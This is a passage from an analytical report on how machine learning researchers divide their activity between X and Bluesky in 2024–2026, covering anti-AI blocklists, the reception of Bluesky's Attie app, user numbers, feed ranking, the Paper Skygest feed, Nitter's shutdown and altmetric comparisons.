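Anonymizing the data and letting people opt out might have satisfied some critics. About six months earlier, academics had published a set of 235 million posts, which they anonymized and released with instructions for how to ask to be excluded. Neither 404 Media nor Yan mentions a backlash against it, but Bluesky was much smaller then, and X had not yet changed its terms. People who did not want to contribute to AI development at all would presumably have objected to any version.

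### What a block does to a paper's readers

The dispute reached researchers who had nothing to do with the dataset through blocklists, which are shared lists of accounts that users can mute or block all at once. Anyone can publish a list, and people who use it to block accounts may never have heard of most of them. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), a paper by the network's developers, explains that a block prevents mentions, replies and reposts between two accounts and hides each account's posts from the other.

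Suppose a researcher announces a paper on Bluesky, and 100 people who might have read it subscribe to a blocklist that includes the researcher. Those 100 people no longer see the announcement in their feeds, and they can't reply with questions or repost it, so their followers are less likely to see it. If one of them has 20,000 followers, losing that person's repost could matter more than losing the other 99 readers. The researcher also stops seeing what the 100 people write, including any criticism of the paper.

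A block applies only to an account, so a colleague who is not on the blocklist can still post a link to the paper. People who subscribe to an anti-AI blocklist probably didn't follow many machine learning researchers before. A researcher may therefore lose few of their usual readers, and most of the people who miss the paper will be those outside the field who might have seen it by chance.

### Researchers on the lists

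Because van Strien worked at Hugging Face, Bluesky users put many of the company's other researchers and developers on anti-AI blocklists. Yan, who had no part in the dataset, was blocked too, and thinks the same happened to many accounts that discussed machine learning.

Yan responded with his own list of accounts he considered both anti-AI and abusive. Someone on the list shared it with about 20,000 followers. People then left hostile comments on Yan's unrelated posts, including a Thanksgiving message, and some asked to be added to the list. Yan still recommended it to anyone who wanted to discuss AI on Bluesky. The list may have made the network more bearable for them, but it also meant that both sides were now blocking each other in bulk.

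Some of the people in AI Yan quotes had lost interest in Bluesky. One had expected it to become the new home of the data science community and was now taking a break. Another had liked it before the dispute because the feed had good posts from Hugging Face staff, "the only people who really moved there", and less junk. Yan decided to stay on both networks because the community was on both. He noted that several AI researchers were still patiently explaining their work to critics on Bluesky.

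Yan's testimony is valuable, but he was a target of the anger and chose which reactions to quote. He looked at a sample of the critics and found at least a dozen artists, writers and musicians. Together with the accounts that posted adult material, they made up only 10% to 20% of the critics. Most of the rest had ordinary profiles, so the hostility was not confined to people whose work AI might replace.

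Nobody seems to have counted how many machine learning researchers are on these lists or how many people subscribe to them. There is better evidence on blocking in general. *Who's Blocking Whom?* (Galbiati, Bono and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 3.1 million blocks by 219,487 Bluesky users between June and August 2024. Only about 5% of the blocks were between accounts that had interacted directly in the previous week, by a follow, like, reply or repost.

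So most people who block someone have not argued with them shortly beforehand. They may still have read the person's posts, which the data would not show. The study covers blocks between pairs of users, so it probably misses those made by subscribing to a list, and it ends three months before the dataset dispute. It does suggest that blocks attract more blocks. Among accounts a user had recently interacted with, the number of blocks an account had lately received predicted fairly well whether that user would block it too. Galbiati and colleagues warn that a high count can be a sign of harmful behaviour, but also of controversy or of a group shutting someone out.

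Some lists go further and block people because of the accounts they follow. Naked Capitalism's *Bluesky* (2025) quotes Renée DiResta on a dispute in December 2024 over a journalist who writes about transgender healthcare. Tens of thousands of users blocked the journalist, and some shared lists also blocked the journalist's followers. The dispute was not about AI, but a similar list could block a student for following a laboratory that the list's creator dislikes.

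### Bluesky's own AI product

In March 2026 Bluesky announced Attie, a separate app that uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to build custom feeds from people's descriptions of the posts they want to see. *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds* welcomed it as a way for people who can't program to make their own feeds. A researcher could presumably use it to follow new papers on a narrow topic.

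Most replies to Attie's launch were hostile. *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI* (Tangermann, 2026) contrasts the launch with the company's 2024 promise not to train AI on posts. Attie technically didn't break that promise, because it uses an existing model to select posts rather than training one on them. But many users had seen Bluesky as a refuge from AI altogether. When one of them told Jay Graber, the company's founder, that they didn't want Attie, she replied that they didn't have to use it.

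According to MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*, Attie's account became the second most blocked on Bluesky within a day, behind US Vice President JD Vance's. By 31 March, 142,695 users had blocked it and 2,259 followed it. The number of blockers was almost a tenth of Bluesky's daily user count the previous September, though not all the blockers would have been daily users.

MediaCat suggests that popular AI blocklists may account for much of the total, since all of them included Attie. If so, a researcher on the same lists could be hidden from tens of thousands of people. But blocking a company's product is an easy way to protest, and many who blocked Attie individually might not object to a scientist who posts about AI.

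Bluesky kept developing Attie anyway. In October 2026 it added tools for making websites, games, quizzes and polls, according to 24matins' *Attie* (2026). heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026) reports that the company chose to advertise the update on X rather than to its own users. The reaction was mixed this time. *On Attie, atproto, and AI*, published on dame.is, says many users dug up posts from 2025 in which Bluesky had mocked other companies for adding unwanted AI features. The writer, who builds apps for the network full-time, calls a large part of its user base "deeply anti-AI" and finds this ironic because AI coding tools had helped independent developers build many of those apps.

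### People who use AI at work

In August 2026 Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, posted that several people he knew had left Bluesky for X because of the hostility. They used AI agents in their work and said that any mention of this on Bluesky brought "hate and ridicule". Masnick himself reported having good conversations there about productive uses of AI.

Masnick's report (2026) is more credible because he sits on Bluesky's board and had reason to play the problem down. But it is second-hand, he didn't say how many people he meant, and people who use AI agents at work are not necessarily machine learning researchers. He also turned off replies to the thread, which spared him some abuse but prevented people from disagreeing with him there.

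John Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, quoted Masnick's thread and described his own experience. He had recently argued against watermarking AI text, which means steering a model's word choices so that software can later recognize its writing. He says readers elsewhere disagreed with him reasonably about whether watermarks must make prose worse and whether they are a good idea, but most replies on Bluesky were that AI text was gibberish anyway and that he must be hiding his own use of AI. He thinks AI skeptics have a much easier time on X than people who call AI useful have on Bluesky.

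Gruber at least compared reactions to the same articles, but his audience on each network is different, and he decided which replies were typical. In *MacStories and X*, Manton Reece (2026) thought the hostility was harming open networks by pushing people back to X. He was writing after the technology site MacStories had returned to X and some readers had cancelled their memberships in response.

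Testimony of this kind probably makes Bluesky look worse than it is, because people who are content with a network seldom write essays about it. The evidence in Bluesky's favour comes mostly from other fields. PsyPost's *Scientists say X formerly Twitter has lost its professional edge* describes Shiffman and Wester's survey of scientists who had taken up Bluesky. About three-quarters of respondents found X much less useful than before for networking and science communication, and Bluesky was meeting many of their professional needs. But an ecologist can post about a new paper without anyone taking it as a defence of AI, so these results may not reflect the experience of machine learning researchers.

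### Measured attitudes

*AI discourse analyzed we looked at essays Twitter Bluesky*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to measuring opinion. It compared Bluesky with Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, to see how the American left and right discuss AI. The researchers used AI-related keywords to gather about 500,000 Bluesky posts and 70,000 Truth Social posts. They had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, extract claims from 10,000 posts per network and rate how positive or negative each claim was about AI.

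The text describes 64% of claims on Bluesky as "very negative", against 15% on Truth Social. A commenter pointed out that the accompanying graph instead showed 64% of Bluesky claims as only somewhat negative and 15% as very negative, which would give Truth Social the larger share of very negative claims. Someone from the project replied that the work was "fairly low-effort and exploratory" but stood by another result, that Bluesky had almost no clearly positive posts about AI. One of the researchers had also searched the posts by hand and struggled to find any.

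The lack of positive posts fits what Yan, Masnick and Gruber describe. But the study sampled from everyone who posted about AI, so it provides little evidence of how machine learning researchers talk to each other on Bluesky. GPT-5 also sometimes misread jokes and sarcasm. And because the study didn't rate posts on X, the claim that Bluesky is more hostile to AI than X still depends on reports from people who have used both.

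## Which AI communities stayed on X, left or came back

At the end of 2026, staff of the leading AI companies post mainly on X, university researchers are spread across X and Bluesky, and some well-known critics of the industry prefer Bluesky. Nobody has counted these groups, so the evidence comes from journalists' reports, researchers' profiles and statements, and conferences' social media accounts.

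Many people open a Bluesky account but rarely use it, so an account alone is weak evidence that someone is active there. *Bluesky lost half its active users* (Lagidze, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 500 news influencers. By March 2025, 43% of them had a Bluesky account, but almost half of those did not post there regularly. Of the influencers on X, 83% posted there at least four days a week.

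| Group | Where its members mainly post | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the leading AI companies | X | Good: several independent reports and many public announcements |
| Alignment researchers at companies and nonprofits | Probably X, with some Bluesky accounts | Fair for companies, a few profiles for nonprofits |
| University machine learning groups | Both, with no clear majority | Fair: conference accounts, profiles and use of a feed for papers |
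| Natural language processing and AI ethics researchers | Perhaps Bluesky more than X | Weak: a handful of cases |
| Public critics of the industry | Divided, with some mostly on Bluesky | Weak: a handful of cases |

### Company staff and alignment researchers

In September 2026 Axios compared X to a live group chat for people obsessed with AI. Model releases, papers, job moves and technical arguments often appear there before the press covers them. That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X in a thread about his safety concerns, and the post drew over 100 million views. Another Anthropic employee added that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Researchers at Chinese laboratories also use X to reach readers abroad.

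The journalist Casey Newton, who returned to X in October, wrote that people in AI products and policy refuse to leave it "no matter how bad it gets" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Watching X*). Reece thinks the AI community there is still growing, though he bases this on watching the site, not on a count. He runs Micro.blog, a blogging service that competes with closed networks like X, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its growth.

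Some senior people at AI companies do have Bluesky accounts. Flashes, an app for browsing Bluesky, shows profiles for Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist; Shakir Mohamed, a research director at Google DeepMind; and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Hugging Face staff had been among the more visible AI people on Bluesky before the dataset dispute. It isn't clear from their profiles whether Dean and Mohamed post much.

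Alignment researchers at the companies share employers and many colleagues with the people building the models, so they have probably gathered in the same place. Coxon's choice of X fits this. But several alignment and safety researchers have also opened Bluesky accounts. Flashes lists David Lindner of Google DeepMind, Peter Hase of Schmidt Sciences, formerly of Anthropic, and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich.

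There is less evidence on nonprofits. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI policy nonprofit AVERI, has a Bluesky account, as does Daniel Eth, who describes himself there as an alignment person. For government safety institutes, almost the only evidence is the Bluesky account of Nicolas Papernot, who co-directs the research programme of Canada's institute. None of these profiles suggests that its owner has left X. Most of these people probably keep accounts on both networks and get more replies on X.

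### University groups and conferences

Conference organizers want to reach as many authors as possible, so their choice of networks suggests where they think authors are. ICML's communications chairs ran accounts on X, Bluesky and LinkedIn for the 2026 conference. Flashes lists official Bluesky accounts for the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and UAI, and for the computer vision conference ECCV.

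Some of these accounts are active. In May 2026 NeurIPS announced on Bluesky that an annual challenge to reproduce published results would become an official part of its conference. NeurIPS also warns there that it does not monitor comments, so the account is useful for announcements but not for discussion. Having an account does not always mean a conference uses it. ICML's chairs, for example, cannot use its Facebook page, which has 18,000 followers, because nobody knows who has the password.

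Individual academics are easy to find on Bluesky, including Kyunghyun Cho and Julian Togelius of New York University, Mark van der Wilk of Oxford, and Kosta Derpanis of York University in Toronto, who joined in November 2024 and helps run the ECCV account. Paper Skygest, the Bluesky feed for posts about papers, provides better evidence of activity. Greenwood and Garg quote three well-known machine learning researchers who praised it on Bluesky in 2025. Surya Ganguli of Stanford thought it might be the most useful thing he had found on social media. Naomi Saphra, who studies language models, said it made Bluesky useful again for following research after weeks when the ordinary feed had been all politics. Eugene Vinitsky, who works on reinforcement learning, said it was the first feed that felt like "proper academic twitter".

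All three were reading about research on Bluesky, and two of them implied that this had been hard without a filter. The feed's average daily users rose from 889 in April 2025 to 1,147 in August, while Bluesky as a whole was losing daily users. New products often grow for a while regardless, and about half of the people who tried the feed largely stopped using it after a week. Still, around 810 people opened it at least five days a week. They came from all disciplines, so the number in machine learning must be smaller.

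Josh Shepperd, who studies media at the University of Colorado Boulder, thinks Bluesky suits 60 to 70 per cent of all scholars better than X. He also thinks it has become a professional forum where academics talk to each other, while X has more readers (*Has Academic Twitter found its voice again?*, Times Higher Education, 2026). *Differences in disciplinary concentration and linguistic complexity* (Atanasov, 2026) compared posts that mention the word "science" and classed 16.6% of 8,697 Bluesky posts as academic, against 12.7% of 348,900 X posts. This small difference is consistent with Shepperd's view, but the study did not measure who read the posts.

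### Language researchers, ethicists and critics

Researchers in natural language processing and AI ethics might be expected to lean further towards Bluesky, because their work overlaps with linguistics, sociology and philosophy, and academics in the social sciences and humanities opened Bluesky accounts at much higher rates than computer scientists did. The known cases fit, but four people are too few to establish where researchers in either field talk. Saphra works on language, as does Matthew Honnibal, who has a Bluesky account and wrote the widely used text-processing software spaCy. In ethics, Mohamed helped chair the 2025 programme of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and Timnit Gebru has an account on her own institute's Mastodon server.

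Among public critics, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who has long questioned how much AI systems understand, says she posts mostly on Bluesky. Her description of her own habits is better evidence than a profile. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton is on both X and Bluesky, and Flashes lists his Bluesky account.

Critics who want to argue with people at AI companies have to be on X, while those writing for a public that already distrusts these companies will find it on Bluesky. Although Bluesky is generally hostile to AI, not all the researchers who criticize the industry have moved there.

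### What held the AI industry on X

The simplest explanation is that everyone in the industry was waiting for everyone else to move. If 45 of the 50 people whose reactions matter to an OpenAI engineer read only X, an engineer who moves to Bluesky alone loses those 45 readers, however pleasant Bluesky is. All 50 might be happy to move together, but nobody can arrange that. Opening a second account takes little effort, and the practice spread easily among academics, but in this situation the second account has little activity.

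Ecologists and neuroscientists faced the same problem and many of them did move, so something must have made moving harder in AI. One difference is that an AI researcher can reach a wide range of people in one place. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published his first post on X in July 2026, an open letter in favour of open AI models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya were among those who replied. Axios' *X's enduring gravitational pull* (2026) reports that Nvidia was pleased with the response. A young AI researcher can post a paper on X where a future employer, an investor and the author of a rival method may all see it, while ecology has no equivalent group of rich companies competing to hire.

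Employers also draw researchers to X by making announcements there. For example, *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) links to a post on Altman's X account for OpenAI's statement that it would follow Anthropic in accepting embedded safety evaluators.

Live technology shows on X have also drawn an audience of AI insiders, and OpenAI bought one of them, TBPN.

X also changed its feed in ways that probably suit a small, tightly connected group. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, says the feed now favors posts between people who follow each other and sorts audiences more finely by interest. The AI community is a tiny part of X's users, so a feed built around one mass audience would serve it badly.

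### How large the networks are

Similarweb estimates that Bluesky's mobile app averaged about 22.1 million monthly users at the end of 2024 and 10.7 million from April to June 2026, a fall of 52%. Lagidze points out that these figures leave out people who read Bluesky in a browser. The comparison also starts just after the biggest wave of sign-ups, when many people were only trying it out.

| Network | Monthly users | Daily users |
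|---|---|---|
| X | About 550 million (March 2026, company filing) | 125 million on mobile (January 2026, Similarweb) |
| Threads | 500 million (June 2026, Meta) | 141.5 million on mobile (January 2026, Similarweb) |
| Bluesky | 10.7 million in the app (April to June 2026, Similarweb) | About 3 million in the app (July 2026, Similarweb) |

The figure for X comes from a share-offering document filed by SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now reports on X. Social Media Today notes that this is lower than the 600 million X had claimed for two years. The Next Web's *Threads hits 500 million users* reports that Meta prefers to publish monthly totals and gives no current daily figure. Threads has more mobile users than X worldwide, but X still leads in the United States, according to MacRumors' *Threads Usage Overtakes X on Mobile* (2026).

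Similarweb's numbers are estimates. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky’s Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) compares them to opinion polls, but adds that even if Bluesky had three times as many users as Similarweb estimates, X and Threads would still be more than ten times larger. A count of Bluesky activity in bskycheck's *Bluesky in numbers* (2026) gives a lower figure of 1.1 million active accounts on 24 October 2026, of which 456,526 posted. That was a Saturday, and the count probably misses people who only read.

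These totals are a poor measure of where machine learning researchers are, because a few thousand of them could join or leave a network without visibly changing a number in the millions. Size also matters little here, since Threads has more daily mobile users than X and its owner still went to X to talk about AI.

### The returns of 2026

In July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's new AI model on X and Threads at the same time, and he has posted regularly on X since. This was hardly a return, since he had posted there only twice since 2009 and had never really used the site. *Twitter is Back. Shhh… Magic Dance!* (Siegler, 2026) paraphrases him as saying on a podcast that he wanted to get the message out everywhere, and that the AI community in particular is on X. This is some of the best testimony about where the industry is, because Zuckerberg runs a rival network and had every reason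 to prefer another answer.

Federico Viticci returned to X in August 2026 with his site, MacStories, which had publicly left Twitter in 2022. The site covers Apple products and, increasingly, AI tools. Manual do Usuário's *Tech (or political?) choices* attributes the return to commercial reasons. MacStories was losing readers to Google's AI, its subscribers were tired of paying, and Viticci's writing about AI had a larger potential audience on X. He and his partner, John Voorhees, said they rejected Musk's politics and that using X did not endorse them. The site's regular contributors, who had not been told, all quit.

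Viticci posts often on X, while his Bluesky and Mastodon accounts now carry little except automatic links to new articles. A study that counted accounts would record him as using three networks. Some researchers who appear to use both X and Bluesky may have made the same change. Viticci may not benefit from the move, because X's algorithm reportedly gives less reach to posts with outside links.

John Gruber had stopped visiting X when it kept showing him Musk's posts, but in *X Once Again Marks the Spot* (2026) he says he now finds more interesting posts there than on Threads, Bluesky and Mastodon combined. He calls Threads dull and full of reply bait, and says Bluesky and Mastodon are small and make politics unavoidable. He writes that people on X can discuss new AI tools without having to defend using them. He also finds X cheerful and friendly, though that must depend heavily on whom he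 follows. Axios notes that racist and xenophobic views still circulate there and that Musk still uses it to insult critics. Bode (2026), in *Casey Newton And John Gruber Slink Back To Elon Musk’s Right-Wing Propaganda*, dismisses the reasons given for such returns as flimsy rationalization.

Siegler, who never left, says the revival is more about "vibes" than a surge in usage. That seems right. The writers who returned have large audiences and wrote about their decisions, so a few cases got a lot of attention.

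### Whether machine learning researchers returned

There seems to be no documented case of a named machine learning researcher who left X and came back. Viticci, Gruber and Newton are writers, and Huang and Zuckerberg are executives. The nearest evidence is Masnick's report of acquaintances who left Bluesky for X, but he did not say whether any were researchers.

Some academics in other fields returned to X in the summer of 2026 to argue about a plagiarism dispute in Britain. Aine Mahon of University College Dublin told Times Higher Education that she had not seen Academic Twitter so animated in about two years. One controversy is weak evidence of a lasting return, and British universities showed little sign of following. Andy Tattersall, a research communications consultant, has found that more than half of them no longer actively use X.

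Some machine learning researchers may well have returned to X without anyone noticing. Most of those who joined Bluesky kept their X accounts, so someone who went quiet on X in late 2024 could start posting again without opening an account or announcing it. To find them, a study would need each researcher's monthly posts on both networks from 2022 to 2026, to look for a long silence on X followed by renewed activity. Quelle and colleagues compared post counts only between 2022 and 2025, so their study could not detect a return in 2026.

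## How a post about a paper travels on X and on Bluesky

Suppose a doctoral student in machine learning puts a paper on arXiv and announces it with the same thread on X and Bluesky. The first post gives the main result and a figure, the next four explain the method, and the thread includes a link to the paper. The student has 1,500 followers on each network. On X, an algorithm selects which followers see the thread and may also show it to strangers. On Bluesky, who sees it depends more on when followers open the app, who reposts it and which feeds people have chosen.

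### What X rewards

Outsiders know about For You, the default feed on X, mainly from two releases of code, the first of which Twitter published in March 2023. In that version, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for each reader, and the finished feed contained roughly equal numbers from accounts the reader followed and accounts they didn't. A neural network estimated how likely the reader was to like each candidate, repost it, reply to it or respond in some other way. A post's score was the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

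| What the reader might do | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Like the post | 0.5 |
| Repost it | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply and get a reaction from the author | 75 |
| Block or mute the author, or ask to see less | −74 |
| Report the post | −369 |

Suppose a reader has a 4% chance of liking the student's first post, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 0.2% chance of replying. Once weighted, these chances add 0.02, 0.01 and 0.027 to the post's score, for a total of 0.057. If the student instead opens by declaring a popular method obsolete, the same reader might have a 1% chance of liking the post, a 0.2% chance of reposting it and a 2% chance of arguing back. That post would score 0.277, almost five times as high. The 2023 system therefore favoured posts that started conversations, including arguments, unless they led people to block the author. It also gave authors a strong reason to answer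 their critics.

X has since replaced that system. In January 2026 it published the code of the new one, which is built on the same kind of model as Musk's chatbot Grok. It still mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers, and scores each post by adding up weighted probabilities of likes, replies, reposts, blocks and other reactions. It also lowers the score of further posts by an author who already appears in the feed, so announcing a paper five times in a day probably brings diminishing returns. But X didn't publish the weights, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a reply still counts 27 times as much as a like.

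The student's first readers on X will probably be followers who have reacted to earlier posts. If they react again, the system has some evidence that people with similar interests would too. The change that favours posts between people who follow each other should also help someone whose followers are mostly colleagues.

### Where to put the link

X's leaders have given two explanations for why posts with links get less attention. In October 2023 Musk wrote that the algorithm is designed to maximize the time people spend on X, and people who click on links leave. A year later he advised users to describe the linked page in the main post and put the link in a reply. In October 2025 Nikita Bier, X's head of product until August 2026, instead blamed the app's built-in browser. He said that an opened page covered the post, so people forgot to like it or reply, and the algorithm got no clear signal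 of whether the post was good. X began testing a browser that kept the post in view.

A better browser might remove most of the problem if Bier was right, but if Musk's explanation still holds, the student should keep the link out of the first post. There seems to be no public measurement of how much a link to a paper reduces a post's reach, so many authors put it further down the thread as a precaution. Anyone who reposts only the first post then passes on the result without the paper.

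The digital rights group EFF (2026), which left X in April, reported that its 1,500 posts there in 2025 got about 13 million views in total. That is roughly 8,700 per post, less than 3% of the views its tweets averaged in 2018. Most of the drop came before 2025, since its 2024 posts averaged about 9,600 views. Many of EFF's followers were probably the kind of people who left X, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the drop came from a smaller audience and how much from the algorithm showing its posts to fewer people. The figures are also weak evidence about machine learning posts, because the audience for those largely stayed on X.

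### Following, Discover and reposts on Bluesky

Bluesky's Following feed shows the newest posts first, so a follower who opens it ten minutes after the student's announcement will find it near the top. Someone who follows 800 busy accounts and looks in the evening may never scroll down far enough to see it. Links and quarrels don't affect a post's position in this feed, so the student can put the link in the first post.

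The student needs reposts to reach strangers through this feed. If a professor with 10,000 followers reposts the thread, it immediately enters each follower's Following feed, though only those who look soon afterwards are likely to see it. On X, the same repost is one more input to the algorithm, which may show the post to many of the professor's followers or to hardly any.

Two experiments on Twitter, which Greenwood and Garg cite, suggest that a share from a prominent account can matter a great deal. In one, researchers randomly chose which economists' posts about their job-market papers a prominent account would repost. Women whose posts were chosen received 0.9 more job offers on average. In the other, tweets from leading science communicators roughly tripled a paper's downloads but did not significantly increase its citations three years later. No one appears to have repeated either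 experiment on Bluesky.

Bluesky also runs an algorithmic feed called Discover, which includes posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. It could show the student's thread to strangers without a repost, but the thread would compete with politics, jokes and photographs. One researcher wrote that they scrolled once through a feed devoted to papers and found several that Discover hadn't shown them.

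### Custom feeds and Paper Skygest

A custom feed runs on a server owned by whoever built it. When a reader opens the feed, Bluesky sends the server the reader's identifier. The server returns an ordered list of posts, and Bluesky displays them, except any that their authors have deleted or Bluesky's moderators have removed. The feed's builder can use any method to select posts. Several feeds cover AI and machine learning, but each shows every reader the same posts.

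Paper Skygest, which Greenwood and Garg launched on 10 March 2025, makes a separate list for each reader. Its server checks every new public post on Bluesky and keeps those that link to a site for preprints or published papers, or contain at least three keywords typical of paper announcements. It then takes the ten latest of these posts from each account the reader follows, sorts them by time and stores the first 150. It does not take a paper's quality or popularity into account.

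The student's thread would qualify for Paper Skygest because it links to arXiv. A follower who missed it among the political posts in the Following feed could still find it that evening in Paper Skygest, which would not show those posts. But the standard version of Paper Skygest left out reposts, so the professor's followers would not see the thread there unless they also followed the student. By November 2025, Greenwood and Garg were showing a version with reposts to a random group of users.

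About a thousand people used the feed each day, fewer than one in a thousand of Bluesky's daily users. From the launch to 17 September 2025, an average of 1,614 people used it each week. Users opened it about 1.5 million times in total, or 1.1 million excluding a few accounts with implausibly heavy use. Even the lower figure may be too high, because Bluesky sometimes loads a feed before anyone looks at it, and the server cannot distinguish this from a real visit.

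The feed seems to have slightly increased people's attention to papers. Greenwood and Garg compared the activity of 796 users who had already been liking posts about papers in the week before they first opened the feed and the week after. On average, they liked 0.56 more posts about papers in the second week, and the share of their likes that went to papers rose by 3.5 percentage points. There was no comparison group, though, and people probably try a feed for papers when they want to read more of them, so some of the increase might have happened without the feed.

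Users liked fewer than 1% of the posts about papers that appeared in their feeds, so a thread that reached 200 users would get one or two likes. A post at the top of the feed was four times as likely to get a like as one that never rose above fifth place.

Older studies found similar but smaller effects in lists of papers. In some areas of physics, papers at the top of arXiv's daily email had over 50% more citations. Papers listed first in a weekly email of economics working papers got 33% more views. The fourfold difference on Bluesky may partly reflect people who opened the feed because a friend had just posted, but it still suggests that the student should post when colleagues are awake, even in an unranked feed.

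### Bots and the appetite for AI papers

Bots made about 96% of the Bluesky posts that linked to arXiv. Some of these accounts post every new paper in an arXiv category, so the student's paper may appear on Bluesky even if the student never joins, though perhaps in a stream that hardly anyone reads. Greenwood and Garg identified bots by "arxiv" or "bot" in the account name, or by a very high rate of posting. This rule may include a few people who post very often and miss some bots that post less, but the share is so large that these errors hardly matter. Anyone who measures interest in a paper by counting arXiv links on Bluesky will mostly count automated posts.

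Over 39% of the human posts with arXiv links appeared in at least one Paper Skygest user's feed. Papers on AI and machine learning made up a larger share of the places in these feeds, and of likes, than of the posts. The same was true of papers in Computers and Society, an arXiv category that covers the social effects of computing. Posts about quantum physics got likes at lower rates.

The feed shows people only the accounts they have chosen to follow, so AI papers can be popular there even though the network has many opponents of AI. The feed also spread by word of mouth from two researchers at Cornell Tech, so its users probably included many computer scientists. AI papers appeared in more feeds, so they would have collected more likes even if each reader had been no more interested in them than in other papers. The result is good evidence that AI papers have an interested audience on Bluesky,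 but it provides little evidence of how people outside that audience would receive them.

### Reading a thread without an account

Anyone with the link can read the student's whole thread on Bluesky without an account, unless the student has asked apps to hide their posts from logged-out users. Techdirt's *X Kills Nitter And Xcancel* (2026) points out that Bluesky posts are also available through independent apps and websites. Its author, Masnick, is not neutral about Bluesky, but this claim is easy to check.

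X is much less open. People without an account can usually see a single post if they have the link, but not its replies, which include the later posts of a thread. They would see the student's main result and figure without the explanation of the method. If the student had followed Musk's advice about links, they would not see the link to the paper either. Logging in solves this, but Privacy Guides objects in *Alternate X.com Frontend Nitter Announces it Will Continue* (2026) that logging in also lets X keep a long-term record of what people read and tie it to their email address.

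For most of seven years, people could get around the restrictions with Nitter, a free program that fetched public posts from X and displayed them without advertising, tracking or a login. Volunteers ran copies of it, and XCancel was the best known. A reader only had to replace "x.com" in a link with the address of one of these sites. Nitter could also turn a researcher's posts into a news feed that people could follow outside X. According to TNW's *Nitter is offline after seven years, shut down by cease-and-desist letters*, many forums that had banned links to X allowed links to Nitter and XCancel instead.

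On 24 August 2026, X's lawyers demanded that Nitter's sites and code come down permanently. They accused the project of scraping X's data and of using X accounts and session tokens against the rules, and cited a Texas law on computer access and the federal trademark statute. The next day, Nitter's developer announced in *Cease and desist* (zedeus, 2026) that nitter.net was offline and development had stopped for the time being. XCancel also closed.

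Two weeks later the project announced that it would continue, after receiving legal advice that it did not describe. TNW's *Nitter says it will continue despite X Corp's cease-and-desist* found XCancel working again on 8 September. XCancel went offline again on 14 September, after about a week, and Washenko (2026) reported the second closure the next day in *X-viewing services Nitter and XCancel shut down after threats of legal action*. Anyone can copy the code, and a site in Singapore had stayed online after the first round of letters, so some working sites may remain. They are now hard to find and could disappear at any time.

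X had already changed its developer terms in October 2025 to forbid showing its content inside another page through an iframe or anything similar, according to *X forbids displaying content on the web* (Duong, 2025). A lab that wants the student's thread on its website would do better to copy the text or embed the Bluesky version.

Most machine learning researchers have an X account and will hardly notice this. The readers X loses are people who deleted their accounts, such as some of the academics who joined Bluesky, and people outside the field who receive a link from a friend. Nobody knows how many of them would have read a thread about a paper.

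### Which network mentions papers more

*Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (Arroyo-Machado, Robinson-Garcia and Torres-Salinas, 2025) compared mentions of 14,497 papers from January 2024 to March 2025. The papers came from three general science journals and four library and information science journals. The researchers counted how many different accounts had mentioned each paper, using data from Altmetric, a company that tracks such mentions.

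| Journal | Papers | Accounts per paper on X | Accounts per paper on Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 5,836 | 133.4 | 27.6 |
| Science | 2,662 | 68.3 | 15.1 |
| PNAS | 5,201 | 18.7 | 3.6 |

X led by about five to one in all three, but these averages understate Bluesky's position by the end of the period. Altmetric has tracked Bluesky only since October 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *X’s Altmetric hegemony ‘ending’, with Bluesky ‘clear alternative’* (2025). People mostly mention papers soon after publication, so a Nature paper from February 2024 would have a full count of mentions on X but almost none on Bluesky. Altmetric found Bluesky mentions for 51% of the Nature papers, while the researchers' own search of Bluesky found them for 92%.

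The researchers' search found more of the papers but far fewer mentions of each, with an average of 6.9 for Nature. It is unclear why the two methods gave such different results, so the exact ratio between the networks is not very reliable.

Bluesky mentions of Nature papers rose from 440 a week in early November 2024 to 1,412 by the middle of the month, and then stayed high. In an earlier version, *Are there stars in Bluesky?*, which covered only papers from 2024, Arroyo-Machado, Robinson-Garcia and Torres-Salinas (2024) used their own search and found an average of 4.9 Bluesky accounts per Nature paper. The average rose by about two when they added just a few more months.

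From November 2024 to March 2025, the two networks were much closer. Bluesky even provided most of the accounts that mentioned papers in two information science journals, JASIST (65%) and Quantitative Science Studies (56%). But none of the four information science journals had more than 20 Bluesky mentions in any month, so a few enthusiasts could have produced those majorities.

Times Higher Education's *X's dominance 'over' as Bluesky becomes new hub for research* (2025) reports that Digital Science, Altmetric's parent company, found that in March 2025 Bluesky for the first time had more posts linking to research published that year than X did. X still had far more posts about research from all years combined. Mike Taylor of Digital Science thought Bluesky had more original posts, while people on X might have bigger audiences.

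These counts probably understate discussion on X, for two reasons. Arroyo-Machado and colleagues note that tracking discussion of papers there has become harder since Musk bought the company. X's treatment of links also encourages people to put the link further down a thread, and a count based on links misses those who repost only the first post. The data end in March 2025, before Bluesky lost many of its daily users, so it is unknown whether Bluesky kept its lead in new research.

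None of the seven journals publishes mainly machine learning research, which appears mostly as preprints and in conference proceedings. No altmetric study seems to compare the two networks for computer science. The closest result Atanasov cites is an analysis of 2.6 million Bluesky posts about scholarly articles, in which AI and computer science came third, behind medicine and the social sciences. The field therefore had a substantial presence on Bluesky, but because the analysis does not cover X, it cannot show whether that presence was larger or smaller than on X.

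### How people write about science on each network

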